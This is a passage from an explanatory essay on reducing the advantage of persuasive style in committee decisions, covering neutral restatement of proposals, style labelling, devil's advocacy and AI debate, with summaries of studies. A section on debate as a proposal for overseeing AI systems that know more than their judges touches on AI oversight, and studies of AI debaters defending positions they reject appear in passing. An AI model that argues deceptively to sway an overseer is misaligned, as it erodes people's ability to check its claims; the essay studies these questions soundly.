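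It also brings back much of what blind review removes. Reviewers see the author's face and hear their accent, and the instructions allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. An author who understands a proof but is nervous on camera or speaks weak English could lose to a more fluent one. Because submissions are named, STOC's reviewers can also rely on the author's status, as Kusumegi and colleagues feared.

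The organisers describe the rules as experiments, and authors won't learn the decisions until February 2027. Even then, the results will be hard to interpret, because STOC changed several rules at once and has no comparison group of anonymous papers. A more informative trial would have some reviewers first score the papers without seeing names or videos, although they could easily look up authors who have already posted their work publicly.

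## Restating every proposal in the same format

Blind review hides the author's name but leaves the original prose. Restating every proposal in one neutral format removes that prose too, so an author gains nothing from livelier writing, a glossier layout or greater length.

### How to restate a proposal

1. A restater, who may be a person or an AI model, lists each proposal's claims, evidence, costs, risks and uncertainties, and notes the passage that each item came from.
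2. The restater writes these items into fixed fields, in the same order for every proposal and with a word limit for each field. If the proposal has nothing for a field, the restater writes "not stated".
3. The author compares the restatement with the original and can ask for corrections, but has to point to the passage that supports each one.
4. The judges score the restatements without seeing the originals or the authors' names.

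Software can already do much of the extraction. *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) describes a system that searches for unsolved research problems by breaking papers down into records of their assumptions, results and limitations. The system discards any record whose supporting passage doesn't match the text of the paper. When it rewrites a problem in more ambitious terms, a separate AI critic rejects versions that are unsupported or "only rhetorically stronger". A committee could use both checks, although they weren't designed for comparing proposals.

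### One plan, before and after

Suppose the hospital committee receives this plan for the emergency department.

> Our department is at breaking point, and our patients deserve better. The Rapid Care Pathway is a bold and proven answer. A senior nurse will meet every patient at the door and send minor injuries straight to a dedicated team. When Northfield Hospital launched its own pathway, waits tumbled by a remarkable 40 minutes. For a modest £310,000 a year, we can transform the experience of thousands of families. Staff are already excited, and with the right leadership we are confident that recruitment will not be an obstacle.

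The judges would see only the last column of this table, with the field names beside it.

| Field | Word limit | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 25 | A senior nurse assesses every patient on arrival and sends those with minor injuries to a separate team. |
| Expected effect | 15 | Shorter waits. No figure given for this hospital. |
| Evidence | 25 | Waits at Northfield Hospital fell by 40 minutes after it started a similar scheme. No source given. |
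| Cost | 15 | £310,000 a year. Start-up cost not stated. |
| Risks | 25 | Not stated. |
| Uncertainties | 25 | The author expects no difficulty in recruiting staff but gives no figures. |

The restated version leaves out "bold", "proven" and "remarkable". It also makes it much easier to see that the author never predicts how far waits would fall at this hospital and mentions no risks. A careful reader could have noticed these omissions in the original, but only by checking for them.

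The restater has made some choices too. "No source given" is fair, but it is a criticism, and a restater who adds it to one plan and forgets it in another gives the second an unfair advantage. The restater has also left out the statement that the department is at breaking point, although the author works there and may know this better than anything else in the plan.

### A test with consumer complaints

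There is very little direct evidence on how restating proposals affects human groups making real decisions. Professional editing raises experts' ratings of a paper, so style is worth removing, but none of the studies described here compared committees given the original proposals with similar committees given restated ones.

The most direct test, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), used AI judges and Americans' complaints about financial companies. AI models rewrote each complaint in 36 ways, varying the writer's apparent age, location, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini then decided whether the company should do nothing, do something other than pay, or pay. Its decisions were slightly more generous when the writer sounded college-educated or well off.

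Priest then had GPT-4o-mini restate all 36 versions of 500 complaints in one plain, polite, chronological style and decide again. With decisions scored from 0 (no action) to 2 (a payment), the education gap shrank by 94% and the status gap by 87%. When Priest strengthened or weakened the facts of a complaint, the decisions still moved 99% as far as they had without restatement.

The gaps were tiny before restatement, so the percentage reductions make the effects look larger than they were. College-educated styles were 0.63 percentage points more likely to win a payment before restatement and 0.14 points more likely afterwards. The advantage for high-status styles fell by only about half, from 0.80 points to 0.42. The remaining gaps could all be due to chance, and a repeat on 100 of the complaints was too imprecise to confirm that restatement had reduced the gaps.

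Restatement also reversed a slight bias in a second judge, a model called Jev that gives a probability for each remedy. Jev had slightly favoured older-sounding and better-educated writers, but after restatement it slightly favoured younger-sounding and less educated ones. The gaps nearly vanished when Priest restated each complaint in three different neutral styles and averaged the results. So a single "neutral" style can carry a bias of its own, and the direction of that bias may depend on the judge.

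Restating the complaints in one style didn't make decisions on individual complaints noticeably more consistent. Judges still sometimes chose different remedies for two versions of the same complaint, probably because each restatement has its own wording and they react to small differences. A committee could likewise give different scores to two faithful restatements of the same plan.

Other evidence suggests that restatement helps with some errors and not others. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared how people and AI models choose between answers with and without markdown, the code for headings, bullets and bold type. People preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. That bias would be easy to remove by giving every answer the same format. But in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), 72 student maths solutions that an AI judge had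 badly misgraded were rewritten, and 89% of them were still badly misgraded. The judge seems to have had trouble following the students' reasoning, which a change of format won't fix.

### Research ideas in one template

The best-known use of restatement with human judges is an experiment on whether AI can think of good research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics.

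Every idea followed a template with fields for the problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, examples and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and the lead researcher checked that each human idea kept its original content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas blind and rated the AI's as more novel than the humans', at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. Length may explain part of the difference, because even in the same template the AI's ideas averaged 1,186 words and the humans' 902. It's also impossible to tell how much the restatement affected the ratings, because no reviewers saw the ideas in their original style.

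A uniform style didn't make the reviewers agree either. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on whether ideas were in the top or bottom quarter 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting reviewers found an idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up, tested these judgments against results. Each of 43 researchers carried out one randomly assigned idea without knowing whether it came from a human or the AI. Nineteen of the ideas were human and 24 were from the AI. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the finished projects blind.

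| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell by between one and two points on every measure, while scores for the human ideas fell only on the overall measure. The AI's ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ideas on all four measures, although with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The larger fall in the AI's scores is statistically significant. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't easily explain it, since they would have marked the human ideas down just as much.

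Some reviewers who scored the ideas before the work was done assumed that the method would succeed. Some AI plans also promised things that were expensive to deliver. Six of the 24 AI plans proposed studies with human raters. The researchers who carried out those plans used automatic scoring instead, but leaving the six out didn't change the conclusions.

Restating proposals in neutral prose can't do much about this kind of error, because an untested promise fits into a template as easily as a result does. The hospital committee's template should probably have separate fields for what a plan has already achieved somewhere and what its author expects it to achieve, so that judges don't confuse the two.

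### The honesty tax

Fixed fields can also work against authors who admit what they don't know. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared research ideas from four AI systems, including their own, IdeaSpark. They converted every idea into a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words with equations. AI judges then ranked the ideas blind.

IdeaSpark marks any important design choice that it can't settle without guessing and leaves it for the author to decide. In a pilot with five research problems, keeping these marks lowered IdeaSpark by about one place in a ranking of four, putting it behind Claude Opus 4.8, the model it runs on, working without the extra tools. Removing the marks restored its lead. Zhao and colleagues call this penalty an "honesty tax" and removed the marks for the main evaluation, in which IdeaSpark came first on 88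 of 100 problems.

Five problems and a panel of AI judges are thin evidence, but the effect is plausible. A plan that includes the sentence "we don't know whether we can recruit six nurses" looks weaker than one that has the same problem but doesn't mention it.

Stripping the marks made sense in an experiment where only one system produced them. It would be a bad rule for a committee, because the judges need to know if a choice about staffing is unresolved. It would be better to require every plan to list its main uncertainties, and to count a blank field against it. Authors could still fill the field with trivial doubts, so the restater would have to add any serious gaps in the original.

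Zhao and colleagues also found that vagueness can help a proposal even when every proposal has the same sections. Ideas from GPT-5.5, given a single prompt and no tools, scored highest for novelty and came last for quality on every problem. They were so general that the judges could find no earlier work closely matching them. A hospital plan that promises "better patient flow" may escape criticism in the same way, because nobody can say what would count as failure.

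### Labelling style without removing it

An alternative is to leave the proposal as written and tell the judge which parts are style. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested this with SciStyleBench, a collection of 600 research ideas from published papers, each in 15 versions. Some versions are wordier, grander or more confident but keep the same substance. Others have gaps or flaws in the substance, and some of these are also written persuasively.

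The hardest test pairs a strong idea in plain prose with a weak one in hyped prose. The researchers ran it on four general-purpose models. They also tried telling the models to consider the influence of style, and adding notes from a small model trained to identify each text's style, how far it departed from neutral, and how to avoid being swayed by it. The table shows how often the strong, plain idea got the higher score, averaged over three amounts of background reading.

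| AI judge | No help | Told to consider style | Given notes on the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90% | 77% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 15% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 57% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63% | 59% | 83% |
| Average | 55% | 57% | 90% |

A general warning about style had almost no effect on average, while specific notes helped every model. Much of the improvement in the last row comes from Llama. Without Llama, the average rises less, from 70% to 88%. Ties count as failures, so a model that gives both ideas the same score is counted as if the hype had swayed it.

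Another reason for caution is that the benchmark's list of versions includes "hollow" and "flawed" ones. If the notes draw on that whole list, they may sometimes alert the judge to weak substance, not just to style.

This method doesn't rewrite anything, so it avoids the errors of restating and the judge still sees every word. But the experiment didn't address whether people can discount hype once somebody has pointed it out. Style also affected which ideas were shortlisted. Ji and colleagues found that changing the style of the ideas altered about 16% of the places in the top 30, or roughly five ideas.

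### Traces of the author that survive

Restatement should strengthen blind review by removing an author's favourite phrases, but readers may still recognise what the author knows. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* using InsightTrace, a collection of reviews of scientific papers. People wrote some of the reviews before AI help was common. For others, a language model polished a human review, expanded a few human criticisms or wrote the whole review. The task was to tell whether the point made in each sentence came from a person, an AI or both.

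The researchers trained a detector for this, then made the test harder by neutralising the style of the AI-written sentences and then cutting each one down to a short, plain statement of its main point. The detector's score fell from 92–94 out of 100 to 66–68. Random guessing among the three options would score around 33.

So a good deal of the information about origin seems to survive. The true amount is probably smaller, because the researchers left the purely human reviews in their original wording, and the detector could still use their style. The experiment also tested only whether single sentences came from people or AI, so it doesn't show how well anyone could identify who wrote a whole proposal.

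Some of the differences that remain after proposals are restated are differences in substance. About 28% of the human points relied on knowledge from outside the paper, compared with 3% of the AI's. The AI's points were more often generic enough to apply to almost any paper in the field (45% compared with 18%). Rewriting can't hide these differences without deleting content. If a plan mentions that the lift to the new ward breaks down every week, the hospital committee will guess that the porter wrote it, but the committee still needs that information.

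### Errors that make claims sound surer

An AI that restates a proposal can change how certain a claim sounds while keeping everything else. For example, it might turn "may be explained by lung disease" into "is due to lung disease". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase sentences reporting scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the scientific tasks, three models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

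The models also reworked whole research abstracts, which are closer than single sentences to what a committee would restate. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. An AI judged these changes too. On single sentences, it had agreed with the average human reader better than most individual readers did, but the researchers had not checked it on whole abstracts.

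Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the same certainty only cut the share of distorted paraphrases from 51% to 40%. It also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That removes the overall lean towards confidence, but it does little for people whose proposals are still distorted. Larger models from the same companies weren't consistently better.

In a test on radiology reports, the errors also built up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A committee should therefore restate each proposal from the author's own text, not from another AI's summary.

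Restating a proposal can change its meaning as well as its certainty. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. In a separate experiment, heavy use of AI while writing led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Priest also asked two AI auditors to compare restated complaints with their originals. At least one auditor reported a factual change that could affect the remedy in 6.5% of cases, but both did in only 0.2%, so the true rate is unclear.

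The author's check should catch many of these errors, but it works badly for the ones Belem and colleagues found most often. An author will complain if "will cut waits" becomes "may cut waits", but has little reason to object to the reverse change. So somebody without a stake in the plan should check the restatement too, and a rival author would have the strongest motive to find overstatement.

The toy model with five authors gives a rough idea of how much error is tolerable. Suppose restatement removes one author's style bonus of half a standard deviation, but random mistakes in restating make every proposal look better or worse than it is. If the standard deviation of those mistakes is above about 0.25, the winner's average merit is lower than it was with the bonus. For a bonus of one standard deviation, the limit is a little under 0.6. A committee might still accept some loss of quality,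 because random mistakes give no author a lasting advantage.

### What happens to testimony

Other losses occur even when the restater makes no mistakes. The restater might reduce the nurse's account of patients spending a night in a corridor to "Some patients wait overnight in a corridor. Frequency not stated." This is accurate but leaves out most of what she said. The judges no longer learn what those nights were like for the patients, and they lose details that might have helped them decide whether to believe her.

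Sanders wanted citizens to give testimony in their own way, and restatement rules that out. It also favors proposals that already resemble the template. A finance director's plan will come through almost intact, while the nurse's may lose half its content. But someone who writes clumsily or in a second language could gain a great deal from a competent restater.

The committee could add a field for a first-hand account, quoted word for word, with the same limit of about 60 words for everyone. That would bring back some of the advantage of writing well, but only in that field. As with names, the committee could also show the judges the original proposals once they have recorded their first scores.

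### Power over the restatement

Whoever restates the proposals can influence how every one of them is judged. An AI facilitator can steer a group by choosing what to repeat in its summaries, but the group's members have at least heard the discussion. Judges who see only the restatements can't compare them with the original proposals.

Some of this power lies in the template. If it has fields for minutes saved and pounds spent but none for how patients are treated, a plan to improve dignity in the waiting room starts at a disadvantage, however fairly the restater fills it in. The committee should therefore agree on the fields before anyone submits a plan, when nobody knows which plans the fields will favour.

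The restater's remaining influence comes from small decisions, such as which of six claims to keep when there is room for three, or whether to write "no source given". One restater makes these decisions for every plan, so a slight bias will skew every contest in the same direction. It would be especially unwise to let a software vendor's AI restate plans that compete with the vendor's own. Keeping the source passage beside each item and publishing the originals after the decision would make any bias easier to detect.

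A committee can also check for bias in a restater with the fixed-substance test, by having two restaters work separately on the same plan and comparable panels score the two versions. Two copies of the same AI model would be a poor choice for this test because they would probably share the same bias.

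## Mandatory critique: requiring someone to argue against

A fair restatement shows the judges that a plan's author listed no risks, but not what the risks are. Mandatory critique assigns someone to find them. From 1587 the Catholic Church had an official, later known as the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Organisations now use several versions of the role.

| Form | What the critic does | In the hospital committee |
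|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | Attacks the plan without having to offer another | The porter must argue that posting a senior nurse at the door will fail |
| Dialectical inquiry | Builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions | One team assumes that delays start at the front door, the other that they start with a shortage of beds |
| Red team | Works separately from the plan's authors and looks for ways to make it fail | Staff from another hospital rehearse a Saturday night with two nurses off sick |
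| Debate | Argues for one answer against an opponent, in front of a judge | Two AI models argue for and against the plan, and the committee decides |

All four give the group a second advocate, so its members hear more than the best speaker's side. But a critic can also persuade the group through skilled presentation, and requiring someone to object will produce objections to good plans as well as bad ones.

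### Experiments with assigned critics

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published the best-known comparison in 1986. Groups of business students had to recommend a strategy for a company. In the dialectical inquiry groups, half the members wrote down their recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The other half built a counter-plan on contrary assumptions, and the two halves argued until they agreed which assumptions to keep. In the devil's advocacy groups, the second half criticised the plan without proposing another, and the first half revised it until everyone could accept it. The remaining groups talked until they reached a consensus.

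Both kinds of organised conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared groups with their own members to find the source of the improvement. Groups that used either form of conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did, but consensus groups didn't. The critics seem to have helped the groups use abilities their members already had.

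The evidence is less clear on which form works better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, a study of 25 groups by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found better assumptions with devil's advocacy, although the groups using it took longer. In the business simulation used in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions than either alternative, and participants liked it more.

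Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with the expert approach, which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes as basing decisions on analyses and proposals from staff experts. Devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, while dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over it. The expert approach is perhaps the most relevant baseline for a committee that must accept or reject one polished plan.

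Most of these tasks had no correct answer, so the results depend on raters' opinions of written plans. A group that has just defended its assumptions may only have learned to write them down better. A murder mystery avoids this problem because only one suspect is guilty. Roberto (2012) describes a murder mystery experiment in which some groups had a member whose job was to question the others' assumptions and reasoning. Those groups did much better than groups without one.

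### Sincere dissent works better

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued for much of her career that a critic who is playing a part is a poor substitute for a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) contains her account of an early experiment. Groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal-injury case. Each participant learned that two of the others also preferred a low award. In some groups, the remaining member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

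The researchers had written all the other members' arguments in advance, and the dissenter made the same arguments whether sincere or playing devil's advocate. This is nearly a perfect fixed-substance test, since only sincerity changed. The devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, whereas the sincere dissenter led them to think more widely.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real view nobody knew. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, sincere dissent did better than all three. So even a critic who believes the objections loses some influence when assigned to make them.

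Nemeth's explanation in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* is that a person who really disagrees stimulates your own thinking, while you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. Tomaino similarly suggests that people argue less with an AI because they don't expect to change its mind.

Thinking more widely isn't the same as deciding well, but other experiments come closer to testing decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups had a real disagreement, and some used devil's advocacy. The researchers recorded whether members looked mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

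In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups a choice of four job candidates and divided the decisive facts among the members. When all members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, groups hardly ever found the right one. They did so more often when members disagreed at the start, even if nobody had initially preferred the right candidate. A dissenter can therefore help a group without being right, because people who disagree have to explain themselves and reveal facts as they do.

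A committee that has recorded private first votes already knows whether any member sincerely disagrees, and could ask that person to speak before appointing someone to argue against the plan. But if a porter disagrees with a surgeon's plan, speaking up may be risky for the porter.

### AI as the devil's advocate

An AI critic has no career to protect, so it has one less reason than a person to stay quiet. But Nemeth's findings suggest it would be a rather weak critic, because it has no conviction that its colleagues might respect.

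In an early test published in 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had groups make decisions with the help of a computer model's recommendation. A language model argued against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. When it argued against the recommendation, groups seemed to get better at judging when to follow the computer model. Participants rated the language model more highly if it could reply to them, and it usually added little to their workload.

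The AI facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* helped more groups find the best job candidate. It acted as a devil's advocate, suggesting an alternative when members agreed quickly and nobody had raised an objection. It also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, so the experiment can't show how much the criticism contributed. Even with this criticism, groups with the facilitator were more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate.

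### A junior against three seniors

A group at UNIST, a South Korean university, has studied AI critics in groups where disagreement is risky. In Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, 48 people formed 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They had to decide, for example, whom to promote to team leader. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. Juniors believed that they would earn 15,000 won, and that the seniors would decide afterwards whether they deserved another 5,000. (Everyone actually received the same amount.)

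Roughly every eight messages, an AI questioned the majority's view. Participants, especially the juniors, were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision when the AI took part. One junior said it helped not to be the only person with a different opinion.

The team also built a version that could speak for the junior, described in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The junior sends the AI a private message, and the AI rewords it and posts it as its own view. The AI also posts its own objections, so the seniors can't tell whether anyone in the group disagrees with them. The designers expected this to make juniors feel safer.

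It had the opposite effect. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 24 groups, each of which also held one discussion without AI. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI objects | AI objects and relays the junior's views |
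|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors who had an AI to relay their ideas felt they had less influence. They also typed more, though this could be due to chance. Interviews suggest why they felt less influential. The juniors watched the group pass over their ideas because an AI had voiced them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors also had to wait up to eight messages for the AI to speak, and defending the relayed point too warmly might have revealed whose idea it was.

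The relay hid the junior's rank, but it replaced the label "Junior" with "AI", which the seniors seem to have given even less weight. People in Tomaino's experiments changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI, but they had nobody else to talk to, whereas three seniors can carry on talking to one another.

Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, so the exact ratings are uncertain. The 2025 and 2026 papers also contain nearly identical remarks from juniors, so their samples probably overlap. The later result on AI objections may therefore not be independent confirmation. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, but the tasks had no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the juniors should have won more often. Some juniors doubted that the AI was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

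*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* describes a possible vicious circle in which too many objections overload a group, members become dissatisfied and stop using the critic, and decisions get worse. The researchers haven't tested this, but it fits the complaints about workload.

### Debate and the advantage of truth

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The proposal depends on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the model arguing for the truth an advantage.

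Suppose a vendor's AI calculates that a plan costs £310,000, the sum of 64 items, but an opposing AI puts the correct total at £340,000. The committee has time to check only one item.

1. Each side states a subtotal for the first 32 items and another for the last 32.
2. Because their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half.
3. They repeat the process on that half, which leaves 16 items, then eight, four, two and one.
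4. The committee checks the remaining item against the invoice.

The side with the false total has to be wrong about some item, and its opponent can lead the committee there in six steps. In the idealised theory, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle a much larger class of problems by hearing a perfectly played debate than by hearing a single adviser. (Computer scientists call the two classes PSPACE and NP.)

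Many disputes don't break down into claims that people can check. For example, an invoice can't show whether patients would feel better cared for. An argument can also have so many steps that the honest side knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate using questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. After debates, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This is encouraging because it suggests that persuasion can help judges find the truth if both sides are skilled at it. But the judges also had solid evidence to rely on, because software marked which of the debaters' quotations really appeared in the story.

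*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. When the judge could see all the text the debaters had, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Another team found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

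### Judges who already have a view

Committee members usually have an opinion before they hear the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. They judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer. The improvement was largest, at 15.2%, for people with mainstream beliefs. This is encouraging, but a committee most needs debate to help members who start out wrong.

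Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar scientific topics and planted a false general belief in about half of their judges, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related question, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options. The AI judges in the table had no planted beliefs.

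| Judge | What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human judges' improvement is statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that only 92 people judged debates, and with so few, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% for people who heard one adviser. The debate judges also started unusually low, so part of their improvement may be an unlucky group returning to normal.

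Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% after a debate when the researchers had given it a correct general belief, but fell from 13% to 8% when they had given it a false one. The debate apparently gave the model more material to support what it already believed, much as Nemeth's devil's advocates did for people.

Combining several human judges' votes after a debate gave the best results. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate first did not improve the results. In panels made of copies of one AI model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong one.

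### Critics who don't believe their own case

If a truthful debater has an advantage, an AI should argue better for a position it holds than for one it doesn't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested four models on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. They asked each model for its view several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which all four models answered consistently. The models then debated, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

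All four models won more often when they argued for their own view. But in blind comparisons of single arguments, GPT-5 rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to include more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation is that the judge favored the same answers as the debaters. AI models learn from similar text, and this judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. A debater defending the side it favored would then usually be defending the judge's preferred side too, and could win with a worse argument. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether truth has an advantage. It does suggest that an AI critic can write a good case against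 a plan it would support, and still lose because the judge already favors the plan.

The judge also favoured the second speaker when that speaker could answer the first. A committee that always hears the critic last may therefore give criticism an unearned advantage. Having both sides write at the same time, and then reply at the same time, avoids this.

### When a critic makes decisions worse

Suppose 30% of the plans that reach the hospital committee have a serious flaw. A sound plan is worth 1 to the hospital and a flawed one is worth −1. The committee adopts every plan unless the critic persuades it not to. Let *d* be the share of flawed plans that the critic defeats, and *f* the share of sound ones.

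| Critic | *d* | *f* | Flawed share of adopted plans | Average value per plan considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Discerning | 80% | 10% | 9% | 0.57 |
| Weak | 20% | 5% | 27% | 0.43 |
| Persuasive but undiscerning | 80% | 60% | 18% | 0.22 |

The persuasive critic catches as many flawed plans as the discerning one and still leaves the hospital worse off than having no critic. If *q* is the share of plans with a flaw, *L* the loss from a flawed plan and *B* the benefit of a sound one, a critic improves matters only when

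*qdL* > (1 − *q*)*fB*.

With the numbers above, *d* has to be more than 2.3 times *f*, so if a flawed plan did three times as much harm as a sound one did good, even the undiscerning critic would be better than adopting every plan. Harsh critics therefore make more sense for a new operating theatre than for a new rota.

Making a critic more persuasive will usually raise both *d* and *f*. Proponents of debate hope that *d* rises faster because true objections are easier to defend. Whether it does probably depends on whether the judge can check the objections. Khan's judges could check quotations, and more persuasive debaters helped them. The listeners in Hackenburg's experiments couldn't check anything, and false claims persuaded them about as much as true ones.

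The proposer's ability matters too. A human critic facing an AI-written plan is in the same position as the debaters who lost to the AI, so a committee that accepts AI-written plans should give the critic the same tools and space as the proposer. The opposite mismatch is just as bad, because a critic with an AI can respond to a nurse's sound plan with 40 plausible doubts that she has no time to answer.

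The critic also needs the evidence. The AI facilitator in the hiring experiment managed without the candidates' ratings only because the members had the facts and just needed prompting to mention them. If nobody in the room has read the vendor's contract, the same prompting won't reveal a lock-in clause.

### False reassurance

The weak critic in the table slightly improves decisions, but members may treat a plan that survived its criticism as safe, even though 27% of such plans are still flawed. Suppose they therefore skip a pilot that would have caught half of all flawed plans. The average value falls from 0.55 with only the pilot to 0.43 with only the critic.

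Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) show in *Confirmation Bias* how easily people can be reassured when they look for errors and find none. They asked 106 British freelancers two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them judge its answer.

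The research questions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, about what both groups would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4. After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when they were wrong, though confidence rose less in those cases. One participant concluded that the AI's answer must be correct because nothing had specifically disputed it.

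Experts later reviewed GPT-4's research questions for the answers it had got wrong. They thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, and many of those would have taken a long time to pursue. GPT-4 was an old model by 2026. A better model might ask better questions, but its wrong answers would also be harder to detect.

A critic who finds no problems should give the committee a list of what they checked and what they couldn't. Otherwise members may assume, for example, that the critic read the vendor's contract and found it harmless, when the critic never had a copy.

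## Combining the safeguards and testing whether they work

Every safeguard leaves some advantage in place, so a committee might combine several. The case below, including its figures, is invented to show how it could do so. Nobody has tested this procedure.

### Five flood plans

A nine-member city committee has £40 million to spend on flood protection. It receives five proposals: a movable river barrier, a wall, an upstream meadow that would hold floodwater, bigger pumps, and flood doors for individual houses. The engineering firm that hopes to build the barrier had a strong AI model write its 90-page proposal, and the model will also defend it. A residents' group wrote the four-page proposal for flood doors.

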